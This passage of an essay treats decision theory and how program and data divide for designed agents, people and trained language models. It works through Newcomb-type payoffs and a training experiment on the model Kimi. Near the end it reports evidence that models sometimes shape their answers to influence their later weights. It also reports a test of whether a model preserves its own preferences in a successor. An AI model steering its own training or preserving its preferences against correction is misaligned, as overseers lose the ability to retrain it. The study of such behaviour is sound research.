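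Limiting TDT and UDT to designed agents therefore narrows them, but they are still theories of what such an agent should choose. A defender who answers MacAskill by saying that taking Left is part of the best design changes the subject, because MacAskill already agrees with that. To conclude that taking Left is rational, the defender also needs Demski's premise that an agent with the best design always takes the best acts.

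That premise also creates a problem for FDT. In the contest between Alice and Bob, a designer sometimes did best by building a hidden defector, and Schwarz's engineer might do best by building a CDT agent that cares about others. If the best design always takes the best acts, then these agents also act rationally whenever they are the best ones to build. Defenders of FDT can exclude such cases as unfair, but an engineer still has to design for them if they occur in her world.

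### Theories of acts, policies and agents

Cole Wyeth, who works on theories of intelligence at the University of Waterloo, divides the questions further, among three kinds of theory, in his post *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is about which act is best, and it assumes the decision maker is separate from the rest of the world. Wyeth puts CDT here. Policy theory is about which policy is best when others may be able to read the agent's policy, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Agent theory is about what it would be best to build, including the hardware and the limits on its computing power.

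Demski says Wyeth's three theories correspond very roughly to his own three stances, but he sees the stances as ways of looking at one field, while Wyeth wants separate fields. In *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth leaves open how closely the answers about building an agent, describing one and becoming a better one should be connected.

In Wyeth's scheme, TDT and UDT only partly answer the designer's question, because they specify which policy would be best but not which program would come closest to it on her machine. Wyeth mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which is to look for the best program for a particular machine. Wyeth knows of no general way to work out what to build, and doubts that the best thing to build would always be intelligent, since it may be a boat if a flood is coming.

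He also thinks that existing humans have less use for agent theory. Evolution has already fixed most of a person's program, so she can't do much with advice to rewire her whole brain. Action theory suits her better because it helps her choose what to do next, given the program she already has.

In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth says FDT is explicitly a policy theory, and he is fairly convinced that it is correct where it applies. But he thinks it beats CDT only in a very narrow range of problems, unless agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. He expects the logical links between the choices of large, non-identical networks to weaken quickly, and he sees no practical way to calculate them. He would therefore start building an AI from action theory and correct the theory's assumptions where they fail. He expects that an AI more capable than humans might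 discover and adopt a policy theory on its own.

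## A person, who was never divided into program and data

Nobody wrote human beings as code, so the designer reply seems to leave them out. The commenter who made the reply in 2009 added that it also applies to us, to the extent that we help to design ourselves. People do this a little when they adopt rules. If someone resolves to return every favour within a week, the rule is the program and each favour is data. But the brain that chose the rule was never divided this way, and the same brain will decide each time whether to follow it.

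The commenter who compared the division between program and data to a prior thought that people could use an already divided part of themselves to decide how to divide the rest.

### Whether one split can choose the next

The suggestion looks circular, because the theory needs a split between program and data before it can recommend one. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time studied a woman last week and has already set up the boxes for Newcomb's problem. She must now decide whether her recent memories are data or part of her program. She will take one box if she settles on data and both if she settles on program, but she makes that decision using whatever split she already has.

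| Her present split | Value of settling on "data" | Value of settling on "program" | What she settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories are data | $990,000 | $11,000 | Data |
| Memories are program | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Program |

As with the memory of breakfast, she supposes that the forecast changes with her conclusion only if her memories are data. Otherwise, the probability p that box B is full stays the same whatever she concludes.

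Each calculation starts from a split and reaches an answer, so neither is circular. But each answer favors the split she started from, so thinking harder won't move her from one to the other. She settles on "data" from either starting point only for forecasts still to be made, which her conclusion will affect causally.

A person also needs to be divided into program and data. The commenter asked readers to agree that they were, while Hanson said it was rarely obvious to him which part of himself was program. Unlike an AI, a person can't look up the division in a designer's record.

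### What a person can hold constant

Another commenter proposed a criterion that doesn't mention designers. Under it, the program is everything a person fully controls and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem, and the data is everything else.

In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts many rounds, for instance, the program is a complete strategy that the player memorises beforehand and follows perfectly, such as "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move". The data are the moves she has seen so far. Someone who asks how a company should respond to a market can treat everything that determines the company's decisions as the program, and news of the market as the data. If office politics matter, the program is only the person asking, and her colleagues become part of the data. If she is worried about procrastinating, the program is only part of her mind, and her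 habit of putting things off is data too.

The same person could divide program from data in all of these ways. The commenter concluded that nothing is program or data in itself, because the division depends on how we are reasoning about the thing. If so, Hanson is right that a physical object has no single correct division, but each problem might still have one.

The criterion does well in Newcomb's problem. The laws of physics stay constant between last week and today, but the woman doesn't control them, so they aren't her program. Her memories and most of her physical state have changed, so they are data. That leaves her way of deciding as her program, and this split earns $990,000. But it assumes that her way of deciding has stayed constant. If she first read about Newcomb's problem on Thursday and it changed her mind, the predictor who studied her on Monday may have studied a different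 program.

"Controls fully" is a demanding condition for a human being. Suppose the procrastinator is offered a job that is worth 10 to her if she finishes it on time and costs her 20 if she doesn't. If finishing on time is part of her program, she compares "accept and finish", worth 10, with "decline", worth 0, and accepts. If finishing is data, and she thinks she will manage it with probability s, accepting is worth

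```
10 × s − 20 × (1 − s) = 30s − 20
```

She should then accept only if s is above two thirds. To apply this criterion, she has to know how much of her future behavior she controls, which procrastinators tend to misjudge.

The criterion also relies on somebody having stated the problem. In a puzzle, the author lists the possible situations and so determines what varies between them. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter observed that nobody tells human beings what they are supposed to be deciding between, so they have to invent it themselves. If a person leaves last week's examination out of her description of Newcomb's problem, her memories won't vary between the situations she considers, and she may count them as program. The line between program and data then depends on how she frames the problem rather than on a designer.

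One commenter claimed, slightly tongue in cheek, to be all program, and offered this as one useful view among several. On this view, what others call data is just programming in a weaker language. Light entering someone's eyes is a program whose effects she can't foresee, since it might make her flinch or change how she understands the world. Taken literally, this is Hanson's extreme case of a program with no data, which only an exact duplicate would share. In practice, the commenter usually moved the boundary between program and data to suit the purpose, much as one does when applying the control criterion.

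The joke also reflects a real difference between people and many machines. An engineer can build a machine whose inputs never alter its decision procedure. A person who hears a good argument for TDT may decide differently from then on, in which case the argument began as data and became part of her program.

Another commenter suggested that the conscious mind is the program, with memories and sensations as the data, because a copy that kept this division would still feel like the same person. That may be a good answer to a question about survival, but it gives a predictor no reason to divide the person the same way. She may forecast someone's choice from habits that the person isn't conscious of.

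### Values tied to oneself

Even with an agreed split between program and data, UDT may not suit human values. As Wei Dai argued about the bomb problem, the theory can't represent an agent that cares only about itself. His post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among the open problems. Philosophers call selfish values of this kind indexical, because they depend on which person one is. Humans seem to have indexical values, but UDT assumes that agents don't.

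He adds that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, so someone who has them can have reason to stop acting on them. Suppose a woman is about to be copied. Copy 1 will face a loss of 5, which it can avoid by pressing a button that makes copy 2 lose 8. Before the copying, she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy. She expects to lose 4 if copy 1 presses and 2.5 if it doesn't, so she would like to bind copy 1 not to press. But if she wakes up as copy 1 and cares only about herself, she presses. A UDT agent compares total losses of 8 and 5 and doesn't press, because UDT has no way to express copy 1's preference for avoiding its own loss.

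In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a reader tried to explain the conflict away by arguing that even a selfish person in the bomb problem would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. If she later prefers Right, the reader said, she has only failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her. Wei Dai agreed that she would want to commit, but thought she could answer that she hadn't done so and that, given her values, it was now rational to take Right. He wasn't sure how to answer her unless somebody could show that such values are mistaken.

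The reader then suggested that she could commit to UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only the copies who saw the bomb and had made no earlier commitment. Under UDT, she would then take Right. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but she would no longer be selfish in the same way. Her new values might seem alien to her, and she might want to think for a long time before adopting them. Until she did, UDT would still not fit her values. She also probably couldn't make the commitment binding without some futuristic way of altering herself.

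A designer has neither difficulty, because she can give an AI a utility function over whole histories from the start. Wei Dai also points out that UDT gives the agent its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so how its decision relates to another agent's is a well-defined mathematical question. A person has no such strings to work from, and Dai says he doesn't know how people are supposed to reason about these relations.

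### One general commitment

In July 2026, the blogger Elias Schmied suggested that people can get most of what these theories offer without calling them theories of rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* starts with a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Schmied assumes that everyone would bind themselves beforehand not to pay, if they could. There are many other situations like this, and nobody can list them all in advance, but a person can make one general commitment now. In every such situation, she will act in whatever way it would have been good to bind herself to beforehand.

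Schmied calls this the great commitment, and calls the study of what it covers commitment theory. Decision theory would still be about which acts are rational, while commitment theory would be about how we should make our future selves act irrationally. For example, a hitchhiker who has made the commitment would love to keep her money once she is in the city, but she pays because she has bound herself to. Schmied thinks the practical recommendations match those of FDT, and that the commitment is psychologically possible. People already do something similar when they tell themselves in the evening to get up early, and then get up although they don't feel like it.

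One reader would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past self's commitment but would not burn to death for it, and accepted that this meant doing worse overall. Another thought making such commitments might be better left to future AIs that can modify themselves, since people manage well enough without them and might lock in bad ones. In the comments on the post's Substack copy, Schmied answered that the commitment is deliberately vague, so if it turns out to require something crazy, a person can decide that she never meant anything like that.

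This makes the commitment safer but weaker. The driver in the desert wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay, and if she can later decide that paying was one of the crazy cases, he has to predict that decision too. An engineer who fixes a machine's policy doesn't give it this option.

A person also can't be certain how firm her commitment is. One LessWrong reader wrote a different ending to the bomb story, in which the person looks at the bomb, concludes that the predictor must have seen a weakness in her resolve, and takes Right. The numbers support her first conclusion. Suppose she had thought there was only a one in a million chance that she would give in and take Right. The predictor almost always plants the bomb for people who will take Right, and plants it for one in 10^24 of those who will take Left. The odds that she will give in are then

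```
10^−6 / 10^−24 = 10^18 to 1
```

The bomb is therefore overwhelming evidence that her commitment will fail. This makes a person who sees the bomb, takes Left anyway and burns even rarer than the puzzle suggests, though it doesn't show that she ought to take Right. An AI that could prove from its own code that it will take Left would instead have to conclude that the predictor had made a mistake.

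### Forecasts made before the commitment

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. still takes both boxes from any predictor that read its code before then. A commenter on Substack, apparently Yudkowsky, raised the same objection to the great commitment. If a CDT agent makes the commitment, it ends up following what people on LessWrong call Son-of-CDT, not FDT, and it loses every contest over who commits first.

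Schmied replied that humans have practically no such problem, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. A predictor would matter only if it had foreseen, before a person decided, whether she would make the great commitment or adopt FDT, which are very similar.

This is a good answer for ordinary predictors. Suppose a mother guesses how her ten-year-old daughter will one day choose in Newcomb's problem, and such guesses are right 60% of the time. If the guess depended on which theory the daughter eventually adopted, one box would be worth $600,000 to her and both boxes $401,000. But the mother bases her guess on her daughter's character as a child, and would surely have made the same guess whether the girl was going to make the great commitment or become a follower of FDT. The daughter therefore loses nothing by taking the extra $1,000. This answer depends on the fact that nobody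 keeps an exact record of a person's brain from before she committed. In the retro blackmail case, the researcher did have a copy of the AI's original code.

The reply covers predictors but not people who happen to reason alike. When two similar strangers play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither one's commitment affects the other. Schmied accepts that a person in such a case still needs the right account of what would follow from her choice, but treats this as a separate issue, the one CDT and EDT disagree about. But Hanson's objection began with this issue. To judge how closely a stranger's choice is linked to hers, the person has to know which parts of her thinking they share, and the great commitment doesn't help her find out.

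Another reader noticed that a person who makes the commitment today, using an ordinary decision theory, has reason to disregard only what she learns afterward. If she already knows that Omega's coin landed on heads, she gains nothing by binding herself to pay for the sake of the tails case. UDT would have her decide as she would have before she knew. The reader thought this limit hardly matters in practice but does matter for the theory. The reader also saw it as an advantage, because it spares people some very strange conclusions, such as that they should act to control whether they exist.

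### Giving up the word "rational"

Wei Dai objected to the proposal for a different reason. He thought it conceded too much by saying that we should force our future selves to be irrational, when no one had yet ruled out a more elegant account in which a person does what is rational at all times. He also cared more about getting the concept of rationality right than about making the recommendations easier to accept.

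Schmied largely agreed. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents commitment theory as a way to begin a conversation, and Schmied wouldn't want people on LessWrong to adopt it as their actual view. Schmied thinks it fails in the end because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions, such as whether other possible worlds exist or whether a person is her algorithm. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that which act is rational and which algorithm is rational are two different questions, as in the old conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, but Schmied disagreed. Schmied believes defenders of FDT are right that the act which looks irrational on the spot is the correct one, but that they haven't properly explained why.

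People can use commitment theory to follow much of FDT's advice without settling what their program is. But if Schmied is right that the advice can't be justified without metaphysics, anyone who asks why she should keep a commitment once doing so would leave her worse off may have to ask what her program is after all.

### Dispositions without code

Some philosophers had already asked how a person should be disposed to choose, without assuming that the person runs a program. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition for making decisions is rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as they would under any other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, turns this idea into a kind of experiment and compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests medicines.

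The result of an experiment on Newcomb's problem depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory that people use and lets the forecast vary with it, the people whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene thinks the second experiment is the one that reveals which decisions are rational, since it would be odd if being rational held people back once we set aside differences in luck, ability and accuracy of belief.

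This test works for human beings because the experimenter only has to sort people by the theory they use, without finding the boundary of anybody's program. She can also run a less idealised version with a time limit and ordinary human abilities, where a rough rule that people can apply in a minute might beat a better theory that takes them a year. But the experiment compares people who already use different theories, so a person still has to work out for herself whether her own choice is linked to a forecast made last week, before she had settled on any theory.

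Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tried to repair Gauthier's account. Fisher holds that intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his theory on the ground that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. One of Schmied's readers explained how the theory could handle counterfactual mugging. The person picks a critical point in her past and asks which disposition an ideal reasoner would have adopted with the information she had then. She need not have thought about Omega at the time. If the critical point comes before the coin toss, the ideal reasoner adopts a disposition to pay.

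The theory allows different critical points for different decisions, which suits people whose dispositions change over a lifetime. The reader thought that a single critical point at the beginning of time would be the great commitment, but that nobody could work out such a disposition in full. Schmied answered that a person can commit first and fill in the details later, whereas someone with many separate dispositions will meet situations none of them covers.

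Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes as FDT's closest academic relative, requires even less of a person. She should do what she would have bound herself to do, given her initial beliefs, if she had been able to. She doesn't need willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment, because the theory only concerns which act to choose now.

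To follow Meacham's theory, a person needs to know which beliefs count as her initial ones. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs she ever had, which would be those of a baby. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence, and mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation as another possibility. Either way, she has to work out her own prior, whereas a UDT agent gets its prior from its builder.

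## A trained language model, whose program nobody wrote

The designer reply included a forecast that anyone who builds an agent will very likely have divided it into program and data. In 2009 it was natural to picture a programmer typing out a decision procedure. Companies now build their most capable AI systems differently. Engineers write code for a large neural network and for a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers. The engineers choose the training material and what to reward, but nobody writes the rule the finished model uses to make decisions.

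### Weights as program, conversation as data

Engineers still keep a model's weights separate from its context, the text that contains the conversation. The weights stay the same while people use the model. The model uses them to calculate, from the context, a probability for each possible next piece of text, so one can call the weights the program and the context the data. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a LessWrong post about an experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6, relies on roughly this division when it notes that two copies with the same weights and the same prompt, the text they start from, have effectively the same probability of cooperating.

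Having the same probability doesn't guarantee the same choice. In the experiment's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator loses 1. Let c be the probability that a copy cooperates. The software picks each copy's text at random according to the network's probabilities, so each copy gets on average

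```
c × c × 1  +  c × (1 − c) × (−1)  +  (1 − c) × c × 2  =  c
```

If a copy defines its program as these weights reading this prompt, it assumes that both players have the same probability c of cooperating, and it does best when c is 1. But the program could also include the random picks. The other copy's picks are different, so under this definition it runs a different program. Its move then seems fixed, and defecting is better. Engineers don't choose between these definitions by storing weights and conversations in separate files.

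Models also tend to reason in writing before they answer, and the text they produce becomes data for what they write next. Two copies start from the same prompt, but after a few random picks their texts differ, so the same weights are working on different data. In one sample from the experiment, Kimi first concludes that defecting is better, then notices that the other player is a copy of itself, and changes direction several times before it cooperates. Another copy might have stopped at a different point. An agent that followed Wei Dai's 2009 algorithm, which chooses an output for one input at a time, would need to know whether its input is the prompt it shares with its copy or the reasoning it doesn't share.

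### Instructions inside the data

The context contains instructions as well as facts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. A business that builds a product on Claude can write into the context that Claude should act as "Aria from TechCorp" and discuss only certain subjects. If the weights are the program, this text is data, but it directs what Claude does afterwards. The weights are like the universal Turing machine U, and the business's text is like the description of M on U's tape.

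Other text in the same context isn't supposed to work like this. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email, not as orders. When one instance of Claude directs others, its messages count as instructions to them, but their replies count only as information. So the same sentence can be program or data, depending on who wrote it.

Anthropic has drawn a line between program and data, much as the designer reply predicted. But the line falls within Claude's context, at a different place in every conversation, so Claude has to work out where it is and can't simply take it as given. Askell and colleagues want Claude to use discernment when it is unclear who has which role.

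### How many agents there are

One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and people could call this one agent or thousands. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, treats the boundaries between agents as something designers have to choose. If a manufacturer updates the software in all its self-driving cars together, using data from many of them, it is awkward to say that each car has its own AI. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private, and people may not buy the cars otherwise. The boundary can also differ by purpose, since cars could share all their data while each still protects its own passengers.

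A designer can also create a boundary by erasing memory. Conitzer suggests that if a machine forgets everything before it serves a new user, we may think of it as two agents. He gives the example of a car whose AI takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half of the drivers are careful and get into one such situation, and the other half are careless and get into two. When the AI takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful? Philosophers disagree about a puzzle with the same structure, called Sleeping Beauty. Some would answer 1/2, because half of the drivers are careful and the AI was bound to take over at some point. Others would answer 1/3, because only a third of these situations involve a careful driver.

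The answer can affect what the AI does. Suppose that braking hard gains 1 when the driver is careless and loses 1.5 when the driver is careful. A designer who makes the AI always brake gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 per car, so she wants it to brake. The AI's own calculation depends on its decision theory as well as its belief:

| Probability that the driver is careful | Decision theory | Value of braking | Choice |
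|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 | Doesn't brake |
| 1/2 | EDT | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 | Brakes |
| 1/3 | CDT | 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.17 | Brakes |

An AI that follows EDT counts two gains with a careless driver, because braking now is evidence that it also brakes the other time. Conitzer concludes that it may not matter which belief a designer installs, as long as she combines it with the right decision theory. But he had earlier found cases in which agents that follow EDT accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He also considers comparing whole policies, somewhat as FDT does, and doing without such beliefs, but he hesitates because forming beliefs first and then deciding based on them helps enormously in complex surroundings.

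Conitzer finds some truth in the idea of logical dependence when two cars of the same make meet and each can drive aggressively or defensively. But he points out that the designer can simply commit every car to driving defensively, and he rejects FDT's stronger recommendations. Suppose a perfect predictor pays an agent $100 if it expects that the agent, if unpaid, would do something disastrous to everyone, as bad as losing $1,000. According to Conitzer, FDT requires the agent to cause the disaster even if it first learns of the game after the predictor has decided not to pay.

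Anthropic asks Claude to think about policies for a more ordinary reason. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". In their example, the people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, but a few may want to hurt someone.

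Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question. The answer is worth 1 to each of 999 people, and the last person uses it to do harm H. Answering everyone is better than refusing everyone if H is below 999. A model that evaluates only the current conversation, and assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sender is harmful, gets the same threshold. Choosing one policy for all conversations changes the answer only when the effects of different replies combine. For example, someone might divide a dangerous task into ten requests that each look innocent, and a model that considers them one at a time may help with all ten. Askell and colleagues mention such cases and also warn that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations. Claude can take all this into account without deciding whether it is one agent or thousands.

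### A decision theory that comes from the grading

When nobody writes a model's decision procedure, the one it learns may depend on how somebody scores its behaviour. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. The agent uses a decision theory to decide how to get a high score, and the overseer uses one to estimate how much good an action did.

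In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, if the overseer can see how much money the agent received, she bases the score on the money, and the agent's own theory determines what it does. If she sees only which boxes the agent took, she has to estimate the payoff. Using ordinary conditional probability, she gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. If she reasons causally, she gives 1,000 more for both boxes than for one. Either way, the agent gets the best score by doing what her theory recommends, whatever its own theory is.

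After the agent has taken one box, even an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the box is probably full, so if she scores the agent by an accurate estimate of its winnings, she gives it a high score. To make the agent take both boxes, she has to give scores that misstate how much she thinks it won.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its surroundings and deliberates about its score. He leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes real reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later studied this question for one family of algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

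The Kimi experiment tested it on a language model. The experimenters gave Kimi 32 versions of the twin dilemma. In one of them, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold their price or cut it, and the other stallholder is "another instance of this model with the same weights". For each prompt, Kimi produced sixteen answers. Each answer's grade was the average number of points its move would earn against the other fifteen. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely.

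These are the grades for groups with different numbers of cooperators:

| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, the defectors score about 1.13 more than the cooperators, so training favours defection. As defection becomes more common, the group average falls from 1 towards 0. A group of sixteen cooperators scores far more than a group of sixteen defectors, but the training rule compares answers only within a group, so it never rewards this difference.

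Whoever writes such a rule chooses a split, perhaps without noticing. The rule grades each answer while holding the other fifteen fixed, as a follower of CDT would, although the same weights produced all sixteen. A designer could instead give each move the score it would earn if the other copy made the same move. Cooperating would then score 1 and defecting 0, and training would favour cooperation. The file of weights is the same kind of object under either rule, and she can't learn from it which rule to use.

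### What models answer

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The effect also appeared on DTBench, a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group, 407 of its 537 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask for the model's own view. On the opinion questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

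The experimenters chose their set-up to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on the twin dilemma itself, and they expect other training with several agents to put weaker and noisier pressure on models toward CDT. Companies might also be able to train any such tendency away. A reader who generally prefers FDT commented under the Kimi post that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting too. If so, training could teach a model to defect here without contradicting FDT, but Kimi's answers to abstract questions also moved toward CDT.

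By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol preferred FDT every time when each was asked the same open question 100 times. They may have learned this preference from what people have written about FDT. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports an informal test in which every language model chose one box, though none cited FDT or UDT. A commenter suspected that the models had been trained on text from LessWrong, since some of them called the predictor "Omega".

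A model that endorses a theory doesn't necessarily follow it. The Substack version of the one-boxing post warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons. In some pilot tests, models also seemed less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure and an agent that ran TDT as its program would do both.

The wording of a question matters too. After training, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 tries when the experimenters asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Before training, it had never answered yes. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no in all 20 tries, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it came to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperating is rational. The trained Kimi had the same weights for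 both questions, so one can't identify its decision theory from its weights without also specifying the context.

### Outputs that become weights

The weights stay fixed only between rounds of training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical paper on a language model of that name, describes reinforcement learning in which the model learns continuously from long and varied runs as an agent. The developers let the model generate new runs without waiting for training on earlier ones to finish. What the model writes in one run can therefore change the weights, and so the program, that later runs use.

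In this respect the model resembles Yudkowsky's agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning, except that the training procedure does the rewriting. A model that understood this could choose its answers for their effect on the later weights. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust what they do now because of how it will affect later versions, and some describe those versions as their future selves.

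Suppose Kimi had wanted to remain a cooperator during the experiment. If all sixteen answers cooperate, their grades are equal and training changes nothing. If one defects, it scores 2 against an average of 0.94, and training makes defection more likely. Kimi writes each answer without seeing the others, so each time it has to decide whether it is choosing for all sixteen or only for that one. To keep its later weights cooperative, it would have to reason as if it were choosing for all sixteen, which is the way of reasoning that training is gradually removing.

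A model may also have to design its successor more directly. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which an operator asks a model to develop its replacement. The model chooses whether to give the replacement the model's present preferences or different ones, and whether to train the replacement to see its identity as its own stable preferences. In a second version, the model makes these choices for the successor of an unrelated system. Experimenters can use the choices to distinguish a model that tries to preserve its preferences from one that tries to spread a particular idea of what a self is.

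Humans also pass behaviour on from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies aim for in today's models will have a large influence on later, more powerful ones. OpenAI intends its behavioural guidelines to apply only up to three months ahead. But if Forethought is right, a choice somebody made for one model, even a careless choice of grading rule, could shape later models whose designers never considered it.

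### How much of the forecast came true

The text a language model writes enters its context within minutes and can enter its weights within a training run. This is a case of the general difficulty behind *Embedded Agency*, which is that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no clean boundary between its inputs and outputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove that such difficulties arise for AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent. They focus on a version that treats its own actions and its observations as one sequence to predict. A language model's context is also a single sequence of this kind, containing both its own words and other people's.

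The forecast was right that engineers would divide their systems into parts. Weights and context are as distinct as a program and its data were in 2009. But engineers made this division so that one network could serve many conversations, and how a language model decides depends on both parts. The division is most useful when a model is dealing with an exact copy of itself. Kimi's prompt stated that the other player had the same weights and was reading the same sheet, and this was enough for Kimi to conclude, at first, that it should cooperate.

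The forecast is less helpful about what the program does. In the 2009 picture, a designer who wants a TDT agent writes TDT into it and records which part of the program implements it. Anthropic can write down what it intends, and it uses the constitution in training, but Askell and colleagues warn that training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing. So a model that relied on its designers' description of its program might be wrong about what the program does.

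The division also doesn't help when two different models meet. Suppose Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol play a single prisoner's dilemma. Their weights have nothing in common that an engineer could identify, so by that measure they run different programs. But both models name FDT as the right theory whenever they are asked, and both learned from large amounts of human writing. Whether either should cooperate depends on how closely their reasoning is linked, and neither company has a record of that.
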